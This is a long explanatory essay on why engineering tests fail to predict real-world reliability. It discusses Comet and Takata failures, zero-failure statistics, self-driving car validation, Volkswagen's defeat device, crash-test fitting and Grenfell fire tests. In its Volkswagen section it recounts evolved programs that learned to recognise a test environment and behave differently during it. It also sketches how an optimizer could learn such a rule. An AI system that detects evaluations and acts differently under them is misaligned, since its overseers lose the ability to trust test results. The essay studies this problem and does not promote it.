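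Exponent could build this model because investigators already knew what to look for. Orbital ATK spent 13 months and more than 20,000 hours of testing and analysis on the cause before it would begin an accelerated ageing programme. It warned that, without this knowledge, the programme might reproduce a few failures and still give wrong results for other inflators and conditions. No source suggests that an optimizer chose the propellant, but an optimizer that scored candidates on the standard tests would have had no basis for rejecting it.

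### A specimen unlike the product

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, cruised about twice as high as other airliners of its time. Its cabin therefore had to withstand a pressure difference of about 8.25 pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than usual. De Havilland knew it was going beyond existing experience and tested the cabin extensively. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the public inquiry into two later crashes, notes that "every test is to some extent a compromise" and that de Havilland recognized this.

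British rules required a proof test at one and a third times the working pressure. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure because it believed, as did the regulator, that a cabin that survived this undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. The company pressurized a front section of the cabin about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, then about 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure.

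In 1953, as regulators began to consider fatigue in pressure cabins, de Havilland fatigue-tested the same section. It withstood about 16,000 more cycles at the working pressure before the skin failed at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin seemed ample.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples after 900. The two crashes killed 56 people. Investigators then put the cabin of a third Comet in a water tank and cycled the pressure until the cabin failed, after a total of about 3,060 real and simulated flights.

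FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the difference largely to the earlier overloads. The Comet's squarish windows concentrated stress at their corners. During the strength test, at twice the working pressure, the stress there was high enough to change the properties of the metal, an effect called cold-working, which made the corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never been pressurized to that level, so the later fatigue test on the same specimen overestimated how long their cabins would last.

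Chance differences between cabins are unlikely to explain so large a gap on their own. According to the inquiry, fatigue lives of nominally identical structures under high stress can vary by a factor of at least nine. If the test section, which lasted about 18,000 cycles, had been the longest-lived in a ninefold range, the shortest-lived would have lasted about 2,000. The aircraft lost near Naples had made fewer than 1,000 flights.

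A lesser overload late in an aircraft's life gave no such protection. The Comet lost near Elba had passed a pressure test at 11 pounds per square inch, a third above the working level, two months before the accident. Anyone who relied on that test would have considered the aircraft sound.

De Havilland had calculated an average stress near the window corners but considered testing better evidence than more detailed calculations. Later measurements found much higher stresses at the corners. Relying on the tests meant assuming that the test specimen behaved like the production aircraft. A 1956 British rule removed the need for that assumption by requiring a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

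An assessor should ask how the maker produced each specimen and what happened to it before the test. If an optimizer produces more designs than the laboratory has specimens for, engineers may be tempted to use one specimen for several tests. The factory may also make the product differently from the prototype. A bracket machined from solid metal may pass a test that the same shape would fail if printed from powder, because printing can leave small cavities inside.

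### Whether understanding can replace the missing test

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built equipment like the solar sensor, though he did not work on it directly. He concludes from such projects that a system that has to work the first time in a new environment needs a precise specification of what it should do. Engineers also need a deep understanding of how it works, and a variety of tests whose results they can compare numerically with that understanding. If the two don't match, the engineers know they have missed something.

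He argues that when test conditions differ from conditions of use, only understanding can justify extrapolating from one to the other. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but fail most of the time at high speed in cold rain, and more laps of the track would not reveal this.

Approaching the real conditions gradually does not always help either. Byrnes gives the example of someone who fears that a nuclear weapon of a certain size could ignite the atmosphere. Testing a weapon a tenth as large, and then one a fifth as large, would not show whether the full-size weapon would do so. The Takata inflators similarly behaved normally until the damage passed a threshold. The solar probe's gradual approach was more informative because temperature rises smoothly with sunlight, and engineers had predictions to check at each step.

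Byrnes is writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could, for example, found and run a company on its own for years. He argues that nobody can write a specification for such a system, because much of its value would lie in handling situations that nobody has foreseen. Any safe trial would also differ greatly from a world in which millions of these systems were at work.

One of several objections from readers of Byrnes's essay was that high reliability on narrow tasks is still worth having, just as vehicle engineering is useful even though it cannot solve every traffic problem. Byrnes agreed that this was better than nothing, but answered that his point did not depend on scale, since even a single car would fail in the rain.

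Another reader recommended the accident-prevention methods of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Engineers using these methods specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states in which outside events could cause them, rather than everything a system does. If lightning could destroy a product, for example, they have to design for it being outdoors in a thunderstorm. This works well for a bracket or an inflator, and it helps to fill in the list of service conditions. But somebody still has to think of the dangerous state, and in Takata's case nobody seems to have thought of damp propellant that heats and cools for ten years.

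A third reader suggested building reliable systems from unreliable parts, so that working parts make up for failed ones. This helps if the parts fail independently, but two Takata inflators of the same age in the same car shared a flaw and had been through the same weather. A fourth reader, who had worked on large computing systems, warned that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement requires spending far more money and giving up far more features and speed than the one before, so competitors who accept less reliability would win. This is a reason to expect makers of physical products not to close every gap between test and service conditions.

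Much of Byrnes's argument does not apply to bounded products. A bracket has a specification, and engineers can break as many brackets as they can afford. When a test reproduces the conditions of service, trial and error can work without deep understanding. Byrnes considers this objection and replies that general AI will not allow such tests, but the objection still holds for products that do.

His claim about extrapolation is the part that applies. Each row of the comparison that relies on a model needs a reason to trust that model under untested conditions. "Only understanding" is too strong for many products, because a maker can often change the test instead. De Havilland could have used a fresh cabin for its fatigue test without knowing anything about cold-working. When a product ages over decades, the maker has less choice and has to understand what makes it fail.

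Optimization makes this harder, because a strong search may produce a design that works differently from the ones engineers know. For the seat bracket, engineers would need to explain why its thin struts will survive 20 years of vibration, and the explanation couldn't rely on the fatigue formula that the optimizer used to choose them.

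## Calculating which failure rates a test can rule out

A test that exactly reproduces service conditions can still pass a bad design if the design fails only occasionally. Testing three seat brackets will expose a design that always breaks in an emergency landing, but probably not one that breaks one time in a hundred. A laboratory needs to test more specimens to rule out rarer failures.

Let R be the design's reliability, meaning the probability that one specimen passes. If specimens pass or fail independently, the probability that all of n specimens pass is Rⁿ. Engineers who want to show a reliability of at least R choose n so that a design below that level would seldom get through. The confidence level, C, sets how seldom. At 95% confidence, such a design may pass all n tests at most 5% of the time. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the zero-failure formula:

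n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, 59 passes in a row show a reliability of at least 95%, 299 show at least 99% and 2,995 show at least 99.9%. Three passes show at least 37%, and a single pass shows at least 5%. Ruling out a small failure rate f takes about 3/f tests, all of them passes.

A test plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 specimens instead of 59 to show 95% reliability. If engineers change the design after a failure, the count restarts, because the earlier specimens no longer represent the product.

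A confidence of 95% means that a design too unreliable to meet the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a design that passes has a 95% chance of being reliable. That chance also depends on how many bad designs the optimizer submitted, as in the earlier formula for the gamed share of releases.

### False pass rates for designs that fail rarely

If a gamed design fails a certain share of the time, the probability that it passes every test is its false pass rate.

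| How often the design fails | Passes 59 tests | Passes 299 tests | Passes 2,995 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 5% | 4.8% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1% | 55% | 5.0% | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

A laboratory's false pass rate therefore depends on how often the gamed designs fail. The same 59 tests stop nearly every design that fails 10% of the time but pass more than half of those that fail 1% of the time. If half of a maker's submissions are gamed and each gamed design fails 1% of the time, about 37% of its releases will be gamed, assuming as before that the test rejects 5% of good designs. The earlier calculation, which used a false pass rate of 1%, gave 1%.

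Earlier checks can make this worse. Simulators and first prototypes tend to remove designs that fail often, so the gamed designs that reach the final test may be mostly those that fail rarely.

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the product. In an airliner with 180 seats and one bracket per seat, an emergency landing would tear about two seats loose.

### One failure in a billion hours

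For a product that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. Showing a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is roughly 342,000 years for one unit, or 342 years for a thousand units tested at once.

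Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a target of this kind for critical systems on civil airliners and consider it reasonable. A system that just meets the target would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems.

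In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined several ways around the long test times. They used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Even if 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

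One possible shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. The last of the 23 faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

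Faster testing helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little waiting time to cut.

Another shortcut is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. It then fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two fail together about once in ten billion hours. But the real rate of joint failures could be a thousand times higher, and a 100-year test would still probably show none. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, each run on a million inputs, failed together far more often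 than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian calculation, which combines test results with what engineers believed beforehand. If engineers start with no knowledge of the failure rate and see t hours without failure, they should expect even odds of another t hours without one, so 1,000 hours without failure would give even odds of 1,000 more. They can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably run for a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed that before the test.

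Both papers concern software, but Littlewood and Strigini trace the problem to design faults in complex systems and expect an equally complex machine without software to be just as hard to validate. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejects some later writers' claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit. The failure rate a maker can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulated environment and the program that judges the results were correct.

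### Test miles for automated cars

In 2016 the zero-failure formula became prominent in a debate about self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

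Real fleets will have some deaths, and makers want to show that their cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet that is truly 20% safer would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same 100 cars roughly 500 years. Less severe events take fewer miles to measure because they are more common. A fleet could show that it matches human drivers on injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, and on crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without a reported crash.

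In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much prior evidence can reduce these distances, drawing the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with what an assessor believes before road tests. If an assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that it is at least as safe as they are. With only 10% confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles. For an optimized design, that initial confidence must not come from the simulator used to optimize it.

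An update weakens the evidence from earlier driving. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles it needed, and the maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original car did, because the assessor has no separate reason to trust the new version. If an optimizer produced a new version every month, such evidence would be very hard to accumulate.

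How a maker records failures also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the maker counts failures without recording which kind each one was, even an assessor trying to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

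Fleets are now approaching the distances in the 2016 calculation. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. This is strong evidence about serious crashes on the mapped city streets where the taxis operate. It is weaker evidence about deaths alone, because even 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died and the cars stayed the same. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts three software versions in about ten months of Waymo's crash reports.

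Results for a single city contain less information. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 86% fewer crashes with injuries over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. Over that distance, typical human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries on average, and about a 30% chance of none, so even a perfect record on such crashes would prove little. Waymo obtained all this evidence by operating its taxis, and no test before release could have supplied it.

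### Why optimization can make rare failures likelier

An optimizer that minimizes weight removes material wherever a design's computed strength is higher than it needs to be. In a conventional bracket, perhaps only one of ten critical points is close to its limit, with a 0.01% chance of breaking in an emergency landing. The optimizer will thin the other nine until each has the same 0.01% chance. Every point still meets its own requirement, but if the points break independently, the bracket is now ten times as likely to break, with a chance of about 0.1%. It would still pass all of 59 tests about 94% of the time. Thinning also removes spare strength that would have covered errors in the simulator.

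Thin structures under compression often fail by buckling, a sudden sideways bend or ripple, and they can usually buckle in more than one way. The British engineer J. M. T. Thompson argued in *Optimization as a Generator of Structural Instability* (1972) that simple optimization tends to produce designs in which several kinds of buckling occur at the same load. They can then reinforce one another, and when they do, small imperfections in shape greatly weaken the structure.

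A square, hollow column of fixed length and weight can bow as a whole, or its flat walls can ripple. Wider columns with thinner walls resist bowing better, because the material lies further from the centre, but they ripple more easily. Suppose a thick-walled column bows at a load of 130 and ripples at 200. An optimizer that maximizes the lower of the two figures will make the column about 7% wider and its walls about 7% thinner, so that both figures are 150 and the column's calculated strength is 15% higher.

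In a real column, slight bowing puts extra compression on one side, which makes the wall there ripple early. The rippled wall is less stiff, so the column bows further. Together, the two effects can make the column collapse well below 150, though neither would alone.

In this hypothetical example, the thick-walled column loses 1% of its strength when its imperfections measure 1% of the wall thickness, and 4% when they measure 4%. The thin-walled column loses 10% at an imperfection of 1% and 20% at 4%, because in standard buckling theory the most sensitive structures lose strength in proportion to the square root of a small imperfection. Imperfections average 2% of the wall thickness and follow an exponential distribution, so large ones are rare. The service load is 100.

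| | Thick-walled column | Thin-walled column |
|---|---|---|
| Strength with a perfect shape | 130 | 150 |
| Average strength as built | 127 | 131 |
| Share that fail at the service load | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 260 |

The thin-walled column is still stronger on average, so a laboratory that broke a few of each and compared the averages might well choose it. But it is about 400 times as likely to fail in service as the other column. The design is gamed because its score of 150 depends on a simulator that leaves out imperfections. It has an 80% chance of passing 59 tests at the service load.

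The rates come from invented distributions, and Thompson's argument is theoretical, so neither gives a failure rate for actual products. The argument assumes that buckling limits the design, that the different kinds of buckling interact harmfully, and that the optimizer scores a perfect shape. It has little relevance to a solid bracket that breaks because the metal tears.

### Designs tuned to expected disturbances

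Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control theorist, described a related effect in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). The term refers to systems that efficiently handle the disturbances their designers expected but are fragile to unexpected ones and to design flaws. Their main example is a forest on a grid, where sparks land more often in some places than others, and each spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The designer chooses where to leave firebreaks, and an optimized forest has many where sparks are common and few where they are rare. It loses little timber on average, but an occasional spark in a large unbroken block starts an enormous fire.

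In a smaller version, a forest has a northern and a southern half, and 99% of sparks land in the north. The designer can build 12 firebreaks, and a fire burns 100 hectares divided by the number of firebreaks in its half. Putting 11 firebreaks in the north and one in the south gives the lowest average loss, 10 hectares per spark, compared with 16.7 for an even split. But if the weather changes and half the sparks land in the south, the optimized layout loses an average of 54.5 hectares per spark, while the even split still loses 16.7.

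Testing may not reveal the weakness. If 1% of fires are expected in the south and testers light 59 fires in places that follow the expected pattern, there is a 55% chance that none will be in the south. A design with a 1% failure rate has the same chance of passing 59 tests.

Carlson and Doyle's model assumes that the designer has limited resources, knows the probabilities and minimizes the average loss. It shows how optimization can create this kind of fragility, but it does not measure how common the problem is in engineering. The result also depends on the score, and a designer who cares about rare disasters can give them more weight in it. Moving one firebreak south raises the average loss only from 10 to 10.4 hectares and cuts the worst fire from 100 hectares to 50.

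### How engineers reach high reliability without counting passes

By the zero-failure formula, a maker that tests one aircraft wing to destruction learns almost nothing about whether its wings fail one time in a million. Yet wings very rarely break. Engineers reply that they use more than a test's pass or fail result, and that they know a good deal about a structure before they test it.

Kalra and Paddock similarly note that ordinary car components are much simpler than a self-driving system, and that engineers can define the components' operating conditions and recreate them in a laboratory. Makers of curtain airbags, for example, test how fast the bag inflates at different temperatures and then use crash tests to check that it protects people.

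Littlewood and Strigini list several reasons for confidence in conventional engineering. Designers can make a product strong enough for worse conditions than it will meet. They can calculate its reliability from that of its parts, and they can change a trusted design in small steps, replacing only the weakest parts.

Testing parts can save a lot of work. Suppose a seat fails if any of its four identical bolts fails. A laboratory that pulls 2,995 bolts without a failure has shown a reliability of 99.9% per bolt, or about 99.6% for all four if they fail independently. Showing 99.6% by testing whole seats would take about 750 seats. But the calculation relies on a model of how the load divides between the bolts. If the optimizer has exploited an error in that model, one bolt may carry twice its calculated share, and the bolt tests will have used the wrong load.

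Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designs with few interacting parts and failures that engineers can model simply, because these keep such calculations manageable. An optimizer that rewards only performance does nothing to keep a design simple.

Engineers can also include reliability in the optimization. The optimizer can vary the imperfections at random and reject any design that fails more than once in 10,000 cases, instead of maximizing the strength of a perfect column. It would then reject the thin-walled column and accept the thick-walled one.

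This removes the error that Thompson described, but the assumed distribution of imperfections becomes part of the proxy. If the factory's imperfections average 3% of the wall thickness instead of 2%, about 1 in 2,200 thick-walled columns fails instead of 1 in 100,000. The failure rate depends on how often large imperfections occur, and measuring fifty columns could easily leave engineers unsure of that. As with the strain limit discussed earlier, an optimizer that minimizes weight will also stop right at the permitted failure rate.

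### What a test above the service load adds

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure must withstand to the load expected in service. For aircraft, the ultimate load is usually 1.5 times the limit load. Engineers can learn far more from a test at the higher load than from a pass at the service load, provided they know how much strength varies between specimens.

Suppose one specimen of a bracket with a service load of 100 survives 150. Engineers know from long experience with similar brackets that strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5% of the average. If the average were below about 139, a randomly chosen bracket would have less than a 5% chance of surviving 150, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the average is at least 139. A strength below 100 would then be more than five and a half standard deviations under the average, which happens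 about once in 80 million brackets.

The zero-failure formula gives a reliability of only 5% for the same single pass, even at a load of 150. The extra information comes from the assumption about how strength varies, which lets engineers calculate the failure rate at one load from a result at another.

That assumption can be wrong for an optimized design. If the standard deviation is 10% instead of 5%, the same test shows only that the average is at least 129, and as many as one bracket in 80 could fail at the service load. That is about a million times the highest failure rate the test would allow if the standard deviation were 5%. Among the hollow columns, strength varies by about 2% between thick-walled ones and by 7.5% between thin-walled ones, so experience with the older shape would mislead engineers about how much the newer one varies.

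Engineers can check the spread in strength by loading several specimens until they break and recording each result. Testing ten of each column would probably show that the thin-walled ones vary much more. The predicted failure rate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If engineers fitted a normal distribution to a large sample of thin-walled columns, they would predict one failure in about 1,300 at the service load, when the true rate is one in 260.

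Repeating the pass-or-fail test at a higher load requires less knowledge of the distribution. Raising the load to 15% above the service load cuts the chance that 59 thin-walled columns all survive from 80% to about 2%. A laboratory would need more than 1,000 columns to reach 2% at the service load. However, the thick-walled design, which is good enough for service, also fails this harder test about 17% of the time.

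Raising the load in a test does not help expose failures that do not depend on load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, with no identifiable stress that engineers can increase. If a landing-gear lock opens when two signals reach its computer at the same instant, hanging a heavier weight on the lock will not make the fault appear sooner. An overload can even strengthen a specimen, as it did with the Comet's test cabin.

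A safety factor also scales up only the loads that engineers expected. An optimizer given a purely vertical load may remove every strut that resists a sideways one. The bracket could then survive one and a half times the vertical load but break under a modest push from the side. Similarly, the forest with 11 firebreaks in the north could survive any number of northern fires but burn from a single spark in the south. For an optimized part, a few tests with loads from directions that were left out of the optimization may reveal more than another 59 passes at the specified load.

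## Checking whether designs are fitted to a published test

An optimizer can make a bracket that is strong only in the specified direction, and engineers who know how the laboratory will load the bracket can do the same. A test protocol is the written procedure that states in advance what the laboratory will do and measure. Once designers know the protocol, the test result becomes a proxy too, because a design can score well without having the property that matters, such as clean exhaust or protection in a crash.

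This can happen in at least three ways. A product can detect the test and behave differently during it, its maker can improve it only under the conditions the test covers, or the maker can submit a specimen that differs from the product on sale. People and firms produced all the cases below, some by deliberate deception, and the cases are public only because somebody uncovered them. They show what a physical test can miss, but not how often an AI optimizer's gamed designs would pass one.

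### Products that recognize the test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new diesel car in the United States. The application includes results from a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The laboratory measures nitrogen oxides (NOx), among other pollutants.

In a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realized around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter 2007 NOx limits and attract enough American customers. Employees instead used software to cheat the test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

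According to US prosecutors' account, carried by DieselNet, some of the cars had hardware failures around 2012. Volkswagen's engineers suspected the cause was driving in the test mode, which ran the full controls all the time and put more stress on the exhaust system.

The certification test did not detect the software for several model years, and a small road study exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads. They also had two of the cars tested in a regulator's laboratory. The table gives NOx emissions as multiples of the legal limit.

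| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C | Not tested | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain route |

The report did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later linked the results to Volkswagen. None of the three cars showed a fault code. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so a cold start could not explain the gap.

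Cars A and B averaged well below the limit over repeated laboratory runs, and further runs of the same cycle would probably have given the same result. For a car with such software, the false pass rate is close to 100% however many times the laboratory repeats the test, so the zero-failure formula gives no protection.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, commissioned the study from West Virginia University for about $69,000. The university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), said in a presentation that "serendipity played a major role" in the discovery. After the discovery, the EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

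Volkswagen's employees acted deliberately, but an automated search can produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of unexpected results from programs that evolve. In one account, Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so his system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent.

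Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Mutants that happened to stop on those inputs survived the test and faster mutants that kept copying did not, so the behavior evolved without any plan to deceive him.

An optimizer that tunes engine software could arrive at Volkswagen's result in a similar way if the software receives a signal that differs between test and use, and the score rewards different behaviour in the two. Suppose the score is fuel economy on the road, subject to the NOx limit in the laboratory, and running the full emissions controls uses 4% more fuel. In the laboratory, the car is on rollers and its steering wheel never turns. A rule that runs the full controls only when the steering wheel has been still for a minute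 meets the limit and saves most of the 4%, so it scores better than a rule that always runs them. A solid bracket can't switch its behaviour like this because it has no sensors or software.

Testers can respond by making the test harder to recognize. Ofria gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but the programs then evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Its chance of passing ten independent tests would have been about one in 1,000. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. For a product, the equivalent is to monitor it in service.

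In September 2015 the EPA told car makers that it would add evaluations to look for defeat devices, the legal term for such software, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports. A European Commission working group was already adding on-road tests to the approval of new cars, according to ICCT (2014), a report on 97 trips by 15 diesel cars.

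The gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond Volkswagen. Across 11 major markets, diesel cars and other light diesel vehicles that had met their limits in the laboratory emitted an average of 2.3 times those limits in real use, according to ICCT (2017). These vehicles were approved before Europe required on-road tests for approval, so the figures don't show how much those tests narrowed the gap. The clearest recorded effect of on-road testing is the discovery of the gap, which took three cars and a few routes. An on-road protocol still has to specify which speeds, slopes and temperatures count, and designers can fit a car to those conditions as well.

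### Improving only the tested condition

Emission controls that work well at the speeds and temperatures of the laboratory cycle, but poorly elsewhere, would produce an average gap of 2.3 times even without software that recognizes a test. Crash tests provide a clearer example of this mechanism, with no deception involved.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crashes cars and publishes ratings that buyers use. In 2012 it added a "small overlap" test, in which only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side hits a barrier. This imitates a car clipping a tree or pole, which bypasses the main front structure. Thirteen makers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating.

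IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for driver-side small overlap protection. Engineers ran the mirror image of the driver-side test on the passenger side, at 40 miles per hour. Only one SUV would have rated good, while three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened.

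Inspection would not have found all of these weaknesses. With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. A Subaru and a Mazda looked symmetrical but also had substantially more intrusion on the passenger side. A maker can strengthen one side with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness, and neither is visible from outside.

Some of the differences had other causes. For two of the cars they were small enough to be normal variation between tests, and the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. But a second comparison suggests that the protocol mattered. IIHS ran an older test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier, on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4. Both did about as well on that side as on the driver's side. Countries where people drive on the left run that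 test on the other side of the car, so makers who sell worldwide have a reason to strengthen both sides.

IIHS had encouraged automakers to begin with the driver's side if that helped them improve more vehicles quickly, since a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. *IIHS finds front passenger gets less crash protection* quotes a similar explanation from Toyota, which said it had strengthened the driver's side immediately instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both.

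The improvement on the tested side carried over to real crashes. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal impact than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjustment for factors such as the driver's age and the car's weight. A design fitted to a test can therefore be better than the one it replaced without being as good as its rating suggests.

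An optimizer can reach this result from the score alone. Suppose reinforcing each side adds 5 kilograms, and the score rewards a good driver-side result and low weight. The optimizer will reinforce the driver's side and leave the passenger's side alone, because adding 5 kilograms there would only lower the score. It may also thin the passenger's side to save weight, whereas the car makers seem mostly to have left that side as it was.

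IIHS responded by introducing a passenger-side rating in 2017. A car needed a good or acceptable result on that side to win the institute's top award for 2018, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, as *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* reports. Five of seven small SUVs in a later group earned one, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*, compared with one of seven in 2016.

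With groups this small, chance alone would produce a rise from one to five about one time in 20. The models also differed, and makers might have strengthened the passenger side at the next redesign even without a new rating. Still, the change is large and in the direction IIHS wanted.

A new rating covers one more condition and leaves others untested. The driver-side test was itself added to cover a condition that an older test missed. By 2012 nearly all cars earned good ratings in the older 40% overlap test, yet small overlap crashes accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of those cars, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*.

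### Specimens unlike the product

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread mainly through cladding panels with a plastic core, and the insulation behind them contributed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines how three manufacturers had tested such products.

Celotex made most of the tower's insulation, a combustible foam. Official guidance allowed combustible insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall if the complete wall system had passed a large fire test. For this test, workers build a section of wall with its insulation, fire barriers and cladding. The laboratory then lights a fire against it and records the temperature at fixed points.

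Celotex's first wall failed in February 2014, when flames rose over the top of the rig after 26 minutes. For the second attempt, the company used cladding panels 12 millimetres thick instead of 8 and narrowed the gaps between them. It also added fireproof magnesium oxide boards at the upper temperature sensors, where a reading above 600 °C would have meant failure, and at the top of the rig. Thinner cladding covered the boards so that the surface would look continuous. This wall passed in May 2014.

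The laboratory's report did not mention the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation as acceptable for tall buildings. The inquiry concluded that the technician in charge knew about the boards and deliberately left them out of the report, which he denied. A photograph in the report showed a white layer that matched none of the listed components, but neither of the two colleagues who reviewed the report asked about it.

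The other two makers also relied on tests of something other than what they sold.

| Product | What the laboratory tested | What customers could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Celotex RS5000 insulation | A wall with fireproof boards at the upper sensors | Insulation for walls without those boards |
| Kingspan K15 insulation | An older foam with unbroken foil and, for a separate rating, the foil alone on a fireproof backing | A new foam with perforated foil |
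| Arconic Reynobond 55 PE cladding | Flat panels fixed with rivets | Flat panels, and panels folded into hanging trays called cassettes |

Kingspan argued that official guidance allowed it to test the foil alone, an interpretation the inquiry called artificial. In 2004 Arconic tested a cassette panel, the form later used on Grenfell Tower, but the laboratory stopped the test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing too much heat. The company said it had taken this for a rogue result. It did not repeat the test at the time, and it told customers that the riveted panel's rating also applied to cassettes.

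Most of this became public only after the fire. Celotex says its review found differences between the wall it tested and the wall described in the report. It withdrew the test in January 2018, and an expert's report to the inquiry later revealed the added boards, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation tested with extra fire resisting materials, expert report says*. The body that certified Arconic's panels learned of the failed cassette test in November 2018, also from an expert report.

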